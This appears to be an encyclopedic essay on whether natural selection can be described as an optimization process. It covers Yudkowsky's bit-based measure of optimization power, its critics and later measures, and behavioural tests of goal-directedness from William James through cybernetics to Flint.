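# Natural selection as an optimization process: inferring preference and ability from targets that are hit again and again

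## The inference from repeated success to preference and ability

People often judge what an animal wants by watching what it keeps getting. If a dog turns up with a bone day after day, its owner has reason to believe that it prefers bones to the other things it could get, and that it is able to get bones. Some writers apply the same reasoning to natural selection, which has no mind but keeps producing eyes, wings and other structures that would almost never arise from randomly arranged matter. They call natural selection an *optimization process*, meaning a process that reliably produces outcomes that rank high in some ordering and would be very improbable if nothing were steering towards them. How well the reasoning carries over from dogs to natural selection is a question for epistemology and the philosophy of biology.

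The dog comes from *Optimization Process Notes* (2015), a reader's short set of notes on blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality. The reader argued that each new bone should raise an observer's confidence in both conclusions. The dog's effort is evidence of preference because the dog could have gone after other things but went after the bone. But a dog in a yard containing only bones will also come back with bones, whatever it likes best. So the reader suggested changing the circumstances, perhaps by offering a variety of foods, and seeing whether the dog still takes only the bone. Burying the bone would instead give evidence about ability, because it changes what the dog has to do but not which foods it can choose from.

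Repeated success is evidence of both preference and ability because it usually requires both. A dog that loved bones but could not dig would miss the buried ones, and a dog that could dig up anything but had no favourite would bring home a mix of objects. The reader arrived at the dog example while puzzling over natural selection, which also hits narrow targets reliably. It is easy to talk about what a human wants, but much less obvious what "wants" could mean for natural selection. The reader's notes end with an admission that they are not fully clear about the answer.

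### How natural selection works

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable differences between its members cause differences in survival and reproduction. Peter Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* includes the geneticist Richard Lewontin's summary of it as three conditions: the members of a population vary, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples, in which wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. Their pups inherit the long legs, so a trait that began in one or a few wolves spreads through the population.

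The three conditions make change likely but do not guarantee it. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which taller individuals have slightly more offspring, but also tend to have offspring a little shorter than themselves. The two effects can cancel, leaving the population unchanged.

Much of the heritable variation comes from genes. A gene can exist in several variants, which biologists call alleles, and they follow selection by tracking each allele's frequency, meaning its share of all the copies of that gene in the population. The simplest model has two types, A and B, that reproduce asexually and copy themselves exactly. If a fraction $p$ of the population is of type A, and the two types average $W_A$ and $W_B$ offspring each, then the fraction in the next generation is

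$$p' = \frac{pW_A}{pW_A + (1-p)W_B}$$

Suppose that 1% of a large population carries allele A, and that carriers average 1.03 offspring for every 1 that non-carriers have. After one generation the frequency is 0.0103/1.0003, or about 1.03%, a change too small to notice in the field. But the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 3% every generation, so the allele reaches about 16% of the population after 100 generations, half after about 156, and 99% after about 311.

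A new mutation starts lower still, with a single copy. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, estimates that it takes about $2\ln(N)/s$ generations to reach everyone, where $N$ is the population size and $s$ is the advantage (here 0.03). The formula follows from the same compounding, because the ratio of carriers to non-carriers has to grow from roughly 1 to $N$ to roughly $N$ to 1, a factor of $N^2$, at a rate of $s$ per generation. In a population of 100,000, this takes about 768 generations.

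A beneficial allele may not spread at all. Lightning may strike its first carrier before it breeds, and biologists call such accidental changes in frequency *drift*. Most new beneficial mutations are lost, since the chance that one escapes early loss and spreads is only about $2s$, or 6% for a 3% advantage. As a commenter noted in LessWrong's rerun of *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, this rule holds only for small advantages in very large populations. For a gene that leaves 1.2 copies on average, the rule would give 40%, whereas a textbook figure from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press (2007) gives the chance of leaving lasting descendants as 32%.

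Because luck plays this part, many philosophers and biologists define an organism's fitness as its *expected* reproductive success in a given environment, rather than the number of offspring it happens to have. An organism with an even chance of having no offspring or ten has an expected number of five, though it will never have exactly five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* compares fitness to fragility, since a fit animal can be unlucky and leave no young, just as a fragile glass can never break. The distinction also answers an old complaint that "survival of the fittest" is empty because "fittest" just means "whatever survived". If fitness is a disposition, then "fitter types tend to leave more descendants" is a substantive claim, and it allows for exceptions.

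One allele spreading to 100% of a population is a small change. Darwin proposed that a great many such changes, each building on the last, could turn a light-sensitive patch of skin into an eye.

### Yudkowsky's claim and its caveat

In *Optimization and the Singularity* (June 2008), Yudkowsky argued that intelligence and natural selection are both special cases of optimization. Each hits very small targets in a large search space, and implicit preferences define those targets. The search space is the set of possibilities open to the process. For example, an inventor searches among possible designs, and someone making a plan searches among possible futures.

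His illustration is a car. If someone jumbled its parts at random, the result would almost certainly not be a vehicle of any kind, let alone one as good as the original. Given a preference for travel, the car is therefore an extremely improbable object. This improbability is relative to a baseline, here a random draw from the space of designs, and cars are no longer improbable once a carmaker is at work.

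Yudkowsky reports that audiences often hear this as the creationist argument that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. In *Aiming at the Target* (2008), he accepts the premise about the box but says the creationist overlooks natural selection, which keeps some chance mutations and loses others non-randomly, and so accumulates complexity over billions of years. He argues that only the first replicator, the first thing able to copy itself, had to come from random shaking.

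In the same essay, Yudkowsky describes preferences as a *preference ordering*, in which one of any two outcomes ranks above the other or they tie. He pictures all possible outcomes as a huge disc, with the highest-ranked nearest the centre, and judges a system's ability by how close to the centre its results land. Someone who plays chess against Garry Kasparov cannot predict his next move but can predict with some confidence that he will win. Predicting the win requires beliefs about which positions Kasparov is aiming for and how well he can reach them.

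Yudkowsky takes natural selection's preference ordering to favour "more efficient replicators". According to *Life as a Categorical Information-Handling System* (2026), this means in practice that replicators better matched to their conditions leave more descendants. A better match might have meant faster chemistry for an early microbe, and might mean escaping predators or attracting mates for an animal. The preferences are implicit because nobody wrote the ranking down, and an observer infers it from which types increase.

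Directly after the claim, Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) adds that calling evolution and human beings optimization processes is an approximation, because neither has a consistent utility function. Yudkowsky kept this caveat when he edited the essay into *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, so it cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. His example of such a cycle is an allele A that displaces B, where B displaces C and C displaces A. He concludes that a population going round this cycle is not optimizing anything as it does so.

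A stable preference can look like a cycle, though. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a prisoner whose jailer offers food, water or a good book every few hours will choose different things at different times without being inconsistent. The prisoner may always prefer whichever of the three is currently lacking. People have long disputed whether natural selection has a stable ordering of its own, such as a tendency to maximize fitness.

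### The inference in numbered steps

Yudkowsky never sets the argument out as a list of premises. Put together from his essays and the dog example, it runs as follows.

1. The target is narrow: the outcomes that the system reaches are a small part of those it could have reached.
2. The system hits the target repeatedly.
3. The system still hits the target when circumstances change.
4. No simpler description, one that leaves targets out, predicts the outcomes as well.
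5. So an observer may describe the system as preferring the target and as able to reach it.

Each premise helps rule out a rival explanation. Without the first, the outcome might have happened anyway. *Optimization Process Notes* contrasts breathing oxygen, which is easy on Earth, with owning a diamond sword; someone who reliably obtains diamonds gives much stronger evidence of preference and ability. Yudkowsky measures narrowness as *optimization power*, calculated from the probability that a random draw would do at least as well. The second premise makes luck a less likely explanation. A dog choosing at random among four foods has a 1 in 4 chance of taking the bone on its first try, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking it five times in a row.

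The third premise guards against success that depends on the surroundings staying the same. Commenters on *Aiming at the Target* discussed a driver who follows a list of turns without knowing the destination. On an ordinary day the driver arrives, and the route doesn't reveal this ignorance. If one street is closed, the driver gets lost, whereas someone who knew the destination would find another way.

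The fourth premise is there because it is easy to attribute preferences to a system without explaining anything. Water reaches the foot of a hill again and again, from many starting points, but saying that it prefers to be there adds no information. Robin Hanson, an economist who shared a blog with Yudkowsky at the time, raised a general worry in the comments on *Optimization* that any behaviour will count as the optimization of something unless an observer limits in advance which preferences to consider. Yudkowsky answered that the attribution must be justified by prediction. The observer infers the preferences from part of the evidence, uses them to infer the ability, and then checks both against events that have not yet happened. There is no benefit in viewing a system as an optimization process unless describing its preferences and ability shortens the full account of what it does.

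He illustrates the difference with two examples. Someone playing the chess computer Deep Blue can predict that it will win far more easily than they can predict its moves, so describing it by its goals is useful. But to predict where the balls on a billiard table will stop, an observer normally has to work out each collision. For natural selection, the obvious rival description is the mechanism, the arithmetic of alleles and offspring. Premise 4 concerns whether describing a target lets an observer predict anything that they could not predict as easily from that arithmetic.

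The four premises suggest that the description in step 5 is probably correct, but they don't prove it, because all four could be true of a system whose successes will stop tomorrow. The more varied the successes have been, the more likely the description is to be correct.

### What the conclusion leaves out

In step 5, "preferring" means only that a ranking of outcomes predicts which ones the system will bring about. A dog very likely enjoys its bone, but the argument cannot by itself establish this, because it would apply equally to a dog that felt nothing.

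The conclusion also doesn't imply that the system represents its target anywhere. Yudkowsky's *An Alien God* (2007) uses the example of the rattlesnake's rattle. Nothing outside the snakes decided that a rattle would be useful, and no plan for one existed beforehand. Snakes with slightly better rattles probably survived more often, so the alleles behind those rattles became more common. People have long found this hard to keep in mind. Darwin's critics accused him of personifying nature with the term "natural selection", and according to *The Basics of Evolution Strategies*, he responded by adding "Survival of the Fittest" to the title of the relevant chapter from the fifth edition of *On the Origin of Species*.

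The anatomy of the human retina is evidence that natural selection also lacks foresight. The light-sensitive cells sit behind their own nerve fibres, which have to pass out through the retina and so leave a blind spot. An engineer would turn the retina round, but no single mutation can do that, and an animal with a half-turned retina would be blind. Selection could not favour the first step for the sake of an advantage several steps ahead. A process can therefore be a powerful optimizer, in Yudkowsky's sense, and still produce designs some way short of the best available.

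Foxes have bodies well suited to catching rabbits, and rabbits have bodies well suited to escaping foxes, which makes no sense as the work of one process with one aim. Yudkowsky argues that each reproducing population has its own evolution. Alleles that help foxes catch rabbits spread among foxes, while alleles that help rabbits escape spread among rabbits. The inferred preferences therefore belong to each population's evolution, and asking what nature as a whole prefers would combine the results of processes that work against each other.

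## How narrow a target is, measured in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky explained how to calculate optimization power, his measure of how narrow a target is. An observer needs a preference ordering and a way to compare the sizes of sets of outcomes. For a finite list, counting is enough. The observer counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, then divides by the total number of outcomes. The result is the chance that a random pick would do at least as well.

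These chances quickly become too small to handle comfortably, so Yudkowsky took the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. If $\Omega$ is the set of possible outcomes and $x$ is the one achieved, the optimization power is

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = \log_2 \frac{|\Omega|}{|\{y \in \Omega : y \succeq x\}|}$$

where $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$. The unit is the bit, and each additional bit means that a random pick would do as well half as often. A one-in-a-million outcome is worth 19.9 bits.

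Counting assumes that every outcome is equally likely when nothing is steering. If some are likelier than others, the observer adds up their baseline probabilities $p(y)$ instead:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

### Two worked examples

Suppose a dog likes bones best and takes a bone from among eight foods. Only one outcome in eight ranks that high, so the choice is worth $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Its second favourite would be worth 2 bits, because two of the eight foods rank at least that high, and its least favourite would be worth 0 bits. If bones are so common that a dog picking things up at random would get one half the time, taking a bone is worth only 1 bit.

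Bits from independent choices add up, so picking the bone from eight foods five times in a row, at 3 bits each, comes to 15 bits. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* found this odd, since a machine that solves the same puzzle twice would score double without being any better at puzzles. The commenter suggested measuring the amount of optimization done by the total bits, and the machine's power by the expected bits per attempt.

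The second example is a world of 40 yes-or-no variables, which allow $2^{40}$ outcomes, or about 1.1 trillion. Suppose a process ranks outcomes by how many variables are set to "yes". If it reaches an outcome with 20, a random draw would do at least as well about 56% of the time, so the process has exerted only 0.8 bits. If it reaches 35, a random draw would do at least as well about once in 1.4 million tries, which is 20.5 bits. Only one outcome has all 40, so reaching it takes the full 40 bits.

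Any particular pattern with 20 "yes" settings is just as improbable as all 40, at one in 1.1 trillion. The scores differ because many other patterns rank at least as high as the mixed one. An observer could still cheat by choosing the ordering afterwards. Yudkowsky imagines 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking string, and asks how anyone knows that a mind didn't want exactly that string. If one did, the string would be worth 30 bits. But specifying the string also takes about 30 bits, so assuming that a mind wanted it doesn't make the result any shorter to describe. A target like "as many as possible" has a much shorter description.

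The score does not depend on how much is at stake. In Yudkowsky's example, correctly setting a switch that decides whether the world is saved is worth 1 bit. Another commenter pointed out that an AI whose only goal is for a coin not to land heads can exert at most about 1 bit of optimization, even if it vaporizes the coin and then gathers the energy of a whole star to keep checking that the coin is gone.

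### Why improbability is no argument for a designer

Yudkowsky opened *Optimization* with a remark by the biologist Richard Dawkins that there are vastly more ways of being dead than of being alive. A car contains roughly $10^{29}$ atoms. Trying one random arrangement of them in every Planck interval, about $5 \times 10^{-44}$ seconds, would take many times the age of the universe to produce even a wheeled wagon, and presumably longer to produce a rabbit. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real cases, but the number of bits is clearly enormous.

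The bits measure only how improbable a rabbit would be if its atoms had come together at random. Creationists infer a designer from this kind of improbability, but it is overwhelming evidence against random assembly, which no biologist proposes. Deciding between a designer and cumulative selection would require comparing how probable rabbits are under each hypothesis, and the bits measure neither probability.

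The world of 40 variables shows how different the probabilities can be. Someone who sets all 40 at random will need about 1.1 trillion tries on average to get 40 "yes" settings. If they instead start with 20 "yes" settings, flip one randomly chosen variable at a time, and keep the change only if it adds a "yes", they will finish after about 144 flips on average. The outcome is worth 40 bits in both cases, because the baseline is the same.

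The shortcut works only because each "yes" is an improvement by itself. If 39 yeses were no better than none, selection would not keep the intermediate changes, and the search would be about as slow as random assembly. A critic of natural selection therefore has to show that no series of useful or harmless steps leads to the organism. The odds against shaking a rabbit out of a box do not help show this.

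### The choice of baseline

The same outcome can have very different scores on different baselines. If each of the 40 variables comes out "yes" 90% of the time when left alone, all 40 do about 1.5% of the time, and the outcome is worth 6 bits instead of 40. If one switch controls them all, the outcome is worth 1 bit. Adding irrelevant options also changes the score, even though it makes the task no harder. A program whose task is to print the smallest number it can will print 0, which is worth 33 bits if it could have printed any number of up to ten digits, and 66 bits if it could have used twenty.

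A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) made a similar complaint using the example of tacos, which are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. A baseline could reflect this by making tacos less probable in the desert, but the commenter thought that finding the correct baseline was nearly the whole problem. Another commenter replied that the score is meant to be relative to an observer's beliefs. It measures how surprised an observer would be by the outcome if they believed no optimizer was present, so it stays the same even for someone who knows about the optimizer and isn't surprised.

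It is not always clear what baseline to use for a world without the optimizer. *Meaning and Agency*, an essay quoted in a comment on *Optimisation Measures* (2023), considers a friend driving a visitor to the airport. The visitor can't predict the turns but believes that the friend will get there by whatever route they take. The obvious baseline is a car that turns at random at each junction, which is not what the visitor believes. To construct it, the visitor has to forget the friend's purpose and keep every other belief, and this requires already knowing which part of the world is the agent. The essay concludes that the measure is better for checking on agents that have already been located than for finding them.

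Unlike the visitor, biologists have a standard model of a population without selection, in which mutation and drift continue. In that model, an allele carried by 1% of the population has a 1% chance of eventually spreading to everyone. If an observer ranks that outcome highest, it measures 6.6 bits. Comparing this figure with the bits in a whole wing would be meaningless, because those are measured against randomly arranged atoms.

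### The bottle cap

Even with an agreed baseline, a high score does not prove that something is an optimizer. *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (Daniel Filan, 2018) uses an example Filan credits to Abram Demski, a cap screwed onto a bottle of water. The cap keeps in water that would otherwise probably evaporate or spill. If only one open bottle in a thousand would still be full after a month, a cap that keeps the bottle full scores about 10 bits. *Defining optimization*, a page from an online wiki, treats the cap as the standard case of a small change that greatly reduces the number of possible future states without adding an optimizer.

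Filan concedes that Yudkowsky's full account excludes the bottle cap. The number of bits doesn't rule it out, but premise 4 does, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap. Filan is uneasy about relying on that premise, because he thinks a program could still be an optimizer even if it optimized badly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its code.

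His other example is his liver, which is much harder to describe than a lid. If it stopped working, he would die and his bank balance would be far lower, yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance. He traces the connection to evolution, which built the liver while favouring organisms that reproduce, and which is also a large part of why people have money.

One commenter proposed calling such things "downstream" of an optimizer if some quantity is much higher than it would be without them. Filan answered that natural selection would then be downstream of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns. He prefers a definition based on a system's internal workings. He counts gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts its current answer in whichever direction improves it, as optimization because he can see the answer improve at each step. In a later review he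 wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found a general definition of this kind. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) instead uses robustness as the criterion, meaning that the system still reaches its target after a disturbance.

### Easy searches and exhaustive ones

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments on *Optimization* that the size of a target is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. A tiny target in a huge space is easy to reach if the space is smooth and slopes towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if there is no slope or the slopes lead the wrong way. Phil Goetz, another commenter, gave the example of finding the point nearest to zero, which gets no harder as the space grows or gains dimensions.

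Others have compared tasks whose difficulty doesn't match their scores in bits. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described a program that must output ten million bits in which every bit matches its neighbours. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings would play as a pleasant song, so producing one scores lower, although it is much harder to program. In the discussion of Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a commenter compared subtraction with finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Both tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed, but subtraction is easy and nobody knows an efficient general method for the formulas.

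Yudkowsky replied that difficulty depends on who is searching. A person finds the string of identical bits easy because they immediately think of a short program that produces it. Someone who could only guess complete strings and learn whether each was right would find a song sooner than that string. He also distinguished the programmers of Deep Blue, who did their work once, from the machine, which had to find good moves in every game.

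Yudkowsky had offered the measure as a way to quantify the power of a mind. Legg objected that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get an enormous score, and he seems right that the score is a bad measure of a mind. Yudkowsky replied that he never meant it to measure intelligence, which he defines as *efficient* optimization. This distinction suits natural selection well, because a wing can score a vast number of bits even if it evolved through a smooth series of small improvements, and the score doesn't imply that the process that produced the wing was clever.

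Tim Tyler, also commenting on *Optimization*, complained that if nobody counts the time and resources used, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best. Armstrong replied in the later discussion that resources already affect the score through the outcome. A machine that is still searching when someone smashes it after a year has achieved nothing and scores zero.

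For the 40 variables, an exhaustive search at a million tries per second takes almost 13 days and is certain to score the full 40 bits. If it stops after one day, it has about an 8% chance of finding the best outcome, but it will very probably find one with at least 39 "yes" settings, which scores 34.6 bits. The same algorithm therefore has different scores under different time limits, and Armstrong accepted this. He attached the score to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, and thought the definition failed only for people who wanted to score an algorithm in the abstract.

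Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. On that measure he rates evolution as stupid by human standards, even though people can't yet build a butterfly, because engineers use far less time and material than an ecosystem of millions of species.

### Bits as evidence for an optimizer

Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimized events are strong evidence of the optimization processes that produce them. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared this to a well-known mistake with p-values. The score is based on a tail probability, which is the chance of doing this well or better with no optimizer. To update their beliefs correctly, an observer needs a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the exact outcome with an optimizer to its probability without one.

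An outcome can be unlikely to arise by chance and still be evidence against an optimizer. Suppose an observer knows that any optimizer in the area would exert at least 100 bits, and then sees an outcome worth 10 bits. The chance of doing at least this well without an optimizer is only 1 in 1,024, but the outcome is still evidence against an optimizer because an optimizer would have done far better.

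The commenter allowed that the reasoning works if an optimizer is equally likely to exert any number of bits. Even then, the evidence is weaker than the tail probability suggests. With no optimizer, and a score that can take any value, the chance of a score between 10 and 11 bits is $2^{-10} - 2^{-11}$, or 1 in 2,048. With an optimizer that is equally likely to exert any amount between 0 and 100 bits, the chance is 1 in 100. Such a score therefore favours an optimizer by about 20 to 1, rather than 1,000 to 1.

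Yudkowsky's test by prediction partly anticipates the problem, since successful predictions have to make up for the evidence already used to infer the optimizer, its target and its power. The tail probability alone does not account for that evidence. Expected ability also matters to the argument about designers. The blind spot in the human eye would be rather surprising if a very able engineer had built the eye, but it is unsurprising if selection built it without foresight.

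### Later measures

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes the baseline in its definition as a *default distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some default action. An action may lead to several outcomes, so its score is the average number of bits over those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the action.

This score still doesn't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. *Optimisation Measures* gives a case with three outcomes of utility 0, 3 and 4, all equally likely by default. One action guarantees the middle outcome, and another gives an even chance of the best and the worst. The guarantee has a higher expected utility (3 against 2), but it scores 0.58 bits and the gamble scores 0.79.

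Utilities are hard to use directly because their zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Alex Altair tentatively proposed dividing the rate of change of expected utility by its current size, but then adding a constant to every utility changes the answer. John Wentworth showed how to convert utilities into probabilities, so that maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the average length of a message describing the world. But the difference in bits between two actions is then just their difference in utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles it.

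*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring each utility from the worst outcome, then calculates what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Adding a very bad outcome that has no chance of happening can change this score. In the example above, reaching the best outcome scores 0.81 bits, but adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and zero probability raises this to 1.58 bits. The essay says that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low, but by the formula in *Optimisation Measures* it pushes the score up towards Yudkowsky's original figure, which is $\log_2 3$ here.

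*Optimisation Measures* also gives an impossibility result for six conditions that a measure should meet. The score should change smoothly, not depend on the zero of the utilities or on their unit, be zero when expected utility is unchanged, rise whenever expected utility rises, and average in the ordinary way over uncertain results. The paper proves that any measure meeting all six is just expected utility with some choice of zero and unit, so no substantially new measure can meet them all.

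Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up the averaging condition. It defines the optimization in an action as the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would produce at least as much expected utility:

$$\mathrm{OP}^{+} = \min_{p'\,\succeq\,p_a} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p')$$

Here $p$ is the default distribution, $p_a$ is the distribution that the action produces, and $p'$ ranges over all distributions with at least as much expected utility as $p_a$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. An action does not score higher for changing the world more than that expected utility requires. If a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default, raising the chance of the good one to 75% scores about 0.21 bits. The score grows without limit as that chance approaches 100%, whereas Yudkowsky's measure gives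 1 bit for reaching the good outcome.

Whether a measure of optimization should follow expected utility is debatable. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* asked why someone who wants money should count as exerting less optimization power by robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it than by taking a menial job that pays more. The robbery might well be harder to carry out. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that only agents need utilities, because they must choose between actions with uncertain results, such as a probable small gain and an unlikely large one. Natural selection makes no such choices, since mutations arise and some of their carriers die. If this second commenter is right, a measure that uses only a ranking of outcomes loses less when applied to natural selection than when applied to a mind.

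## Changing the circumstances

If a coin lands heads a hundred times in a row, it is almost certainly not fair, but the run is no reason to think that the coin wants to land heads. As Yudkowsky points out in *Measuring Optimization Power*, an observer can just say that the coin always lands heads.

Repeats under unchanged conditions rule out luck, and after that they add very little. A long run of heads could come from a two-headed coin or from an infallible conjuror tossing an ordinary one. Under both explanations, every further head has a probability of 1, so no number of heads can favour one over the other. The observer could distinguish them by substituting an ordinary coin from their own pocket, because only the conjuror would keep getting heads every time.

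The same holds when success is less than certain. Suppose that the driver who follows a list of turns and a driver who knows the way both arrive on 95% of ordinary days. Even a hundred ordinary trips would not help us tell them apart. But if closing a street cuts the first driver's chance to 5% and leaves the second's at 95%, a single arrival with the street closed is 19 times as likely for the driver who knows the way.

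Yudkowsky says it is helpful to describe something as an optimization process when an observer who disturbs it can no longer predict its steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final outcome.

### Predicting the end without the steps

His main example, in *Belief in Intelligence*, is a trip to the airport in a friend's car. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict before getting into the car that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and had to make completely different turns.

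People usually predict things by starting from the present and working forwards, but some problems allow a short cut. If a coin lies heads up on a table and flips over once a minute, we can tell without picturing each flip that it will show heads after 100 minutes and tails after 37. But Yudkowsky can predict that he will reach the airport without predicting any of the turns on the route, or even knowing where the trip starts. He needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, which is a preference, and that his friend knows the city and plans well enough to get him there, which are parts of an ability.

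A commenter on the essay objected that a pinball's path off the bumpers is hard to calculate, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent. Pinball seems to meet Yudkowsky's condition, since nudging the table makes any prediction of the bounces unreliable but doesn't affect the prediction about the hole.

One reader replied that if the hole were raised or blocked, the ball would end up somewhere else, and an observer would have to consider its possible paths to work out where. This is the most useful reply because it describes a change that would keep the ball from reaching the hole, while a driver can get around a closed road. By this test, though, the difference is one of degree, because the driver would also fail if every road to the airport were closed.

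Another reply was that water never flows uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. Someone objected that superfluids do, and another commenter answered that even superfluids don't climb to a higher energy state to reach a lower one afterwards. This criterion separates water from a person who plans ahead, but it would also exclude natural selection, which has no foresight.

A third reader argued that the odds for each bounce are enough to prove that the ball will reach the bottom, whereas the odds for each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict that he will win. Taken literally, this is wrong, because accurate odds for every move in every possible position would together determine his chance of winning. But no spectator has those odds. Yudkowsky says that he would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, because he can only look for the best move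 he can find himself, yet he would expect Kasparov to win. The argument therefore works for observers with limited knowledge. Yudkowsky accepts this limit and calls his condition an epistemic one. He suggests that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict people from the workings of their brains, without needing to mention what they want.

One commenter found this unremarkable. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The commenter argued that even if the thermostat were hidden in a box, an observer could tell that the box held a control system, because the result would stay the same while the actions varied.

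### Older behavioural tests

William James used this test in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), long before Yudkowsky's essays, when he compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings move towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly when nothing is in his way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another route. Romeo can change his path to reach a fixed end, while the filings' path is fixed and leads to the magnet only by accident. James made the same comparison between air bubbles, which stay trapped in an upturned jar of water, and a frog, which swims back down and escapes round the rim.

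James considered pursuing future ends and choosing the means to them the mark of a mind. Physiologists had already applied this kind of test to frogs with parts of the brain missing. When they put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, it wiped the acid off with its right foot. When they amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one instead. Pflüger and Lewes, whom James discusses, argued that if the acid had merely triggered a movement of the right leg, the frog would only have moved the stump through the air, so the wiping must have had a purpose.

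James reported this argument without endorsing it, and noted that the stump sometimes just moved through the air. Switching legs doesn't establish that a headless frog has a mind, because a second reflex that moved the left leg whenever the irritation continued would produce the same behaviour without any purpose. The amputation does show that the frog has more than one way of removing the acid, which is useful evidence for describing the frog by its target.

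By the 1940s, engineers were building machines that could pass such tests. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the influential essay *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) grew out of wartime work by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, such as reaching a particular object. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement has no final condition, even though someone designed it for a purpose. A gun doesn't meet it either, because someone can fire it at random.

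Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague. They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by *negative feedback*, in which an object's remaining distance from its goal affects what it does next. If a wave knocks the torpedo off course, the signal from the target changes and the torpedo turns back. A machine that corrects too strongly may overshoot further each time and miss its target after wider and wider swings. They saw a similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

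The timing of a disturbance matters. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its movement, so Rosenblueth and colleagues counted the strike as purposeful but without feedback. An observer who moved the frog during the strike would see the snake miss and might wrongly conclude that it hadn't been aiming at the frog. Moving the frog a second before the strike would be a fairer test.

Philosophers then tried to define goal-directedness by patterns of success. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, describes two properties that recur in the work of R. B. Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It is *persistent* if it stays on course for the outcome by compensating for disturbances within a certain range. A falcon shows plasticity by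 heading for nearby prey wherever it starts, and persistence by changing its flight when the prey moves. The definitions don't mention goals or intentions, because Nagel and the others wanted to explain goal-directedness in terms of ordinary causes.

This approach has trouble with goals that aren't reached. In an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but no mouse comes out. Asking what the cat would do if a mouse appeared doesn't identify its goal, because the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, and it isn't crouching there for cream. Tugby adds a case in which the owner offers the cat salmon just as the mouse emerges, and the cat loses interest in the mouse it had been waiting for. A definition could say that the cat would catch the mouse if there were no obstacles, but this is trivially true if an obstacle is anything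 that stops the cat from catching the mouse. If the definition has to list every obstacle instead, nobody can finish writing it.

Because of these difficulties, Tugby considers whether goal-directedness is a real property that causes such behaviour and cannot be reduced to it. The difficulties are less serious for inferring goals from behaviour than for defining goal-directedness in terms of it. Releasing a mouse in front of the cat provides evidence about what the cat is after, even if no set of trials could serve as a definition of having a goal.

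The biologist Daniel McShea revived the two properties and applied them more widely. *Upper-directed systems* (McShea 2012) argues that animals looking for food, thermostats, torpedoes, developing embryos and evolution itself share one form of organization, in which something moves within a larger structure that directs it. A torpedo, for example, moves within the sound spreading out from its target ship. If it drifts off course, the sound still surrounds it, so it can correct itself. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), a chapter setting out a later version of the theory, bases it on Nagel's two properties and says that goal-directedness requires no intention. McShea treats the properties as typical signs of goal-directedness rather than a definition, which avoids some of the problem raised by Scheffler's cat.

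### Flint's definition

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an *optimizing system* in similar terms. The *configuration* of a system is the arrangement of all its parts at one moment. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of configurations, the *target set*, from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*. It keeps doing so even when something disturbs it along the way.

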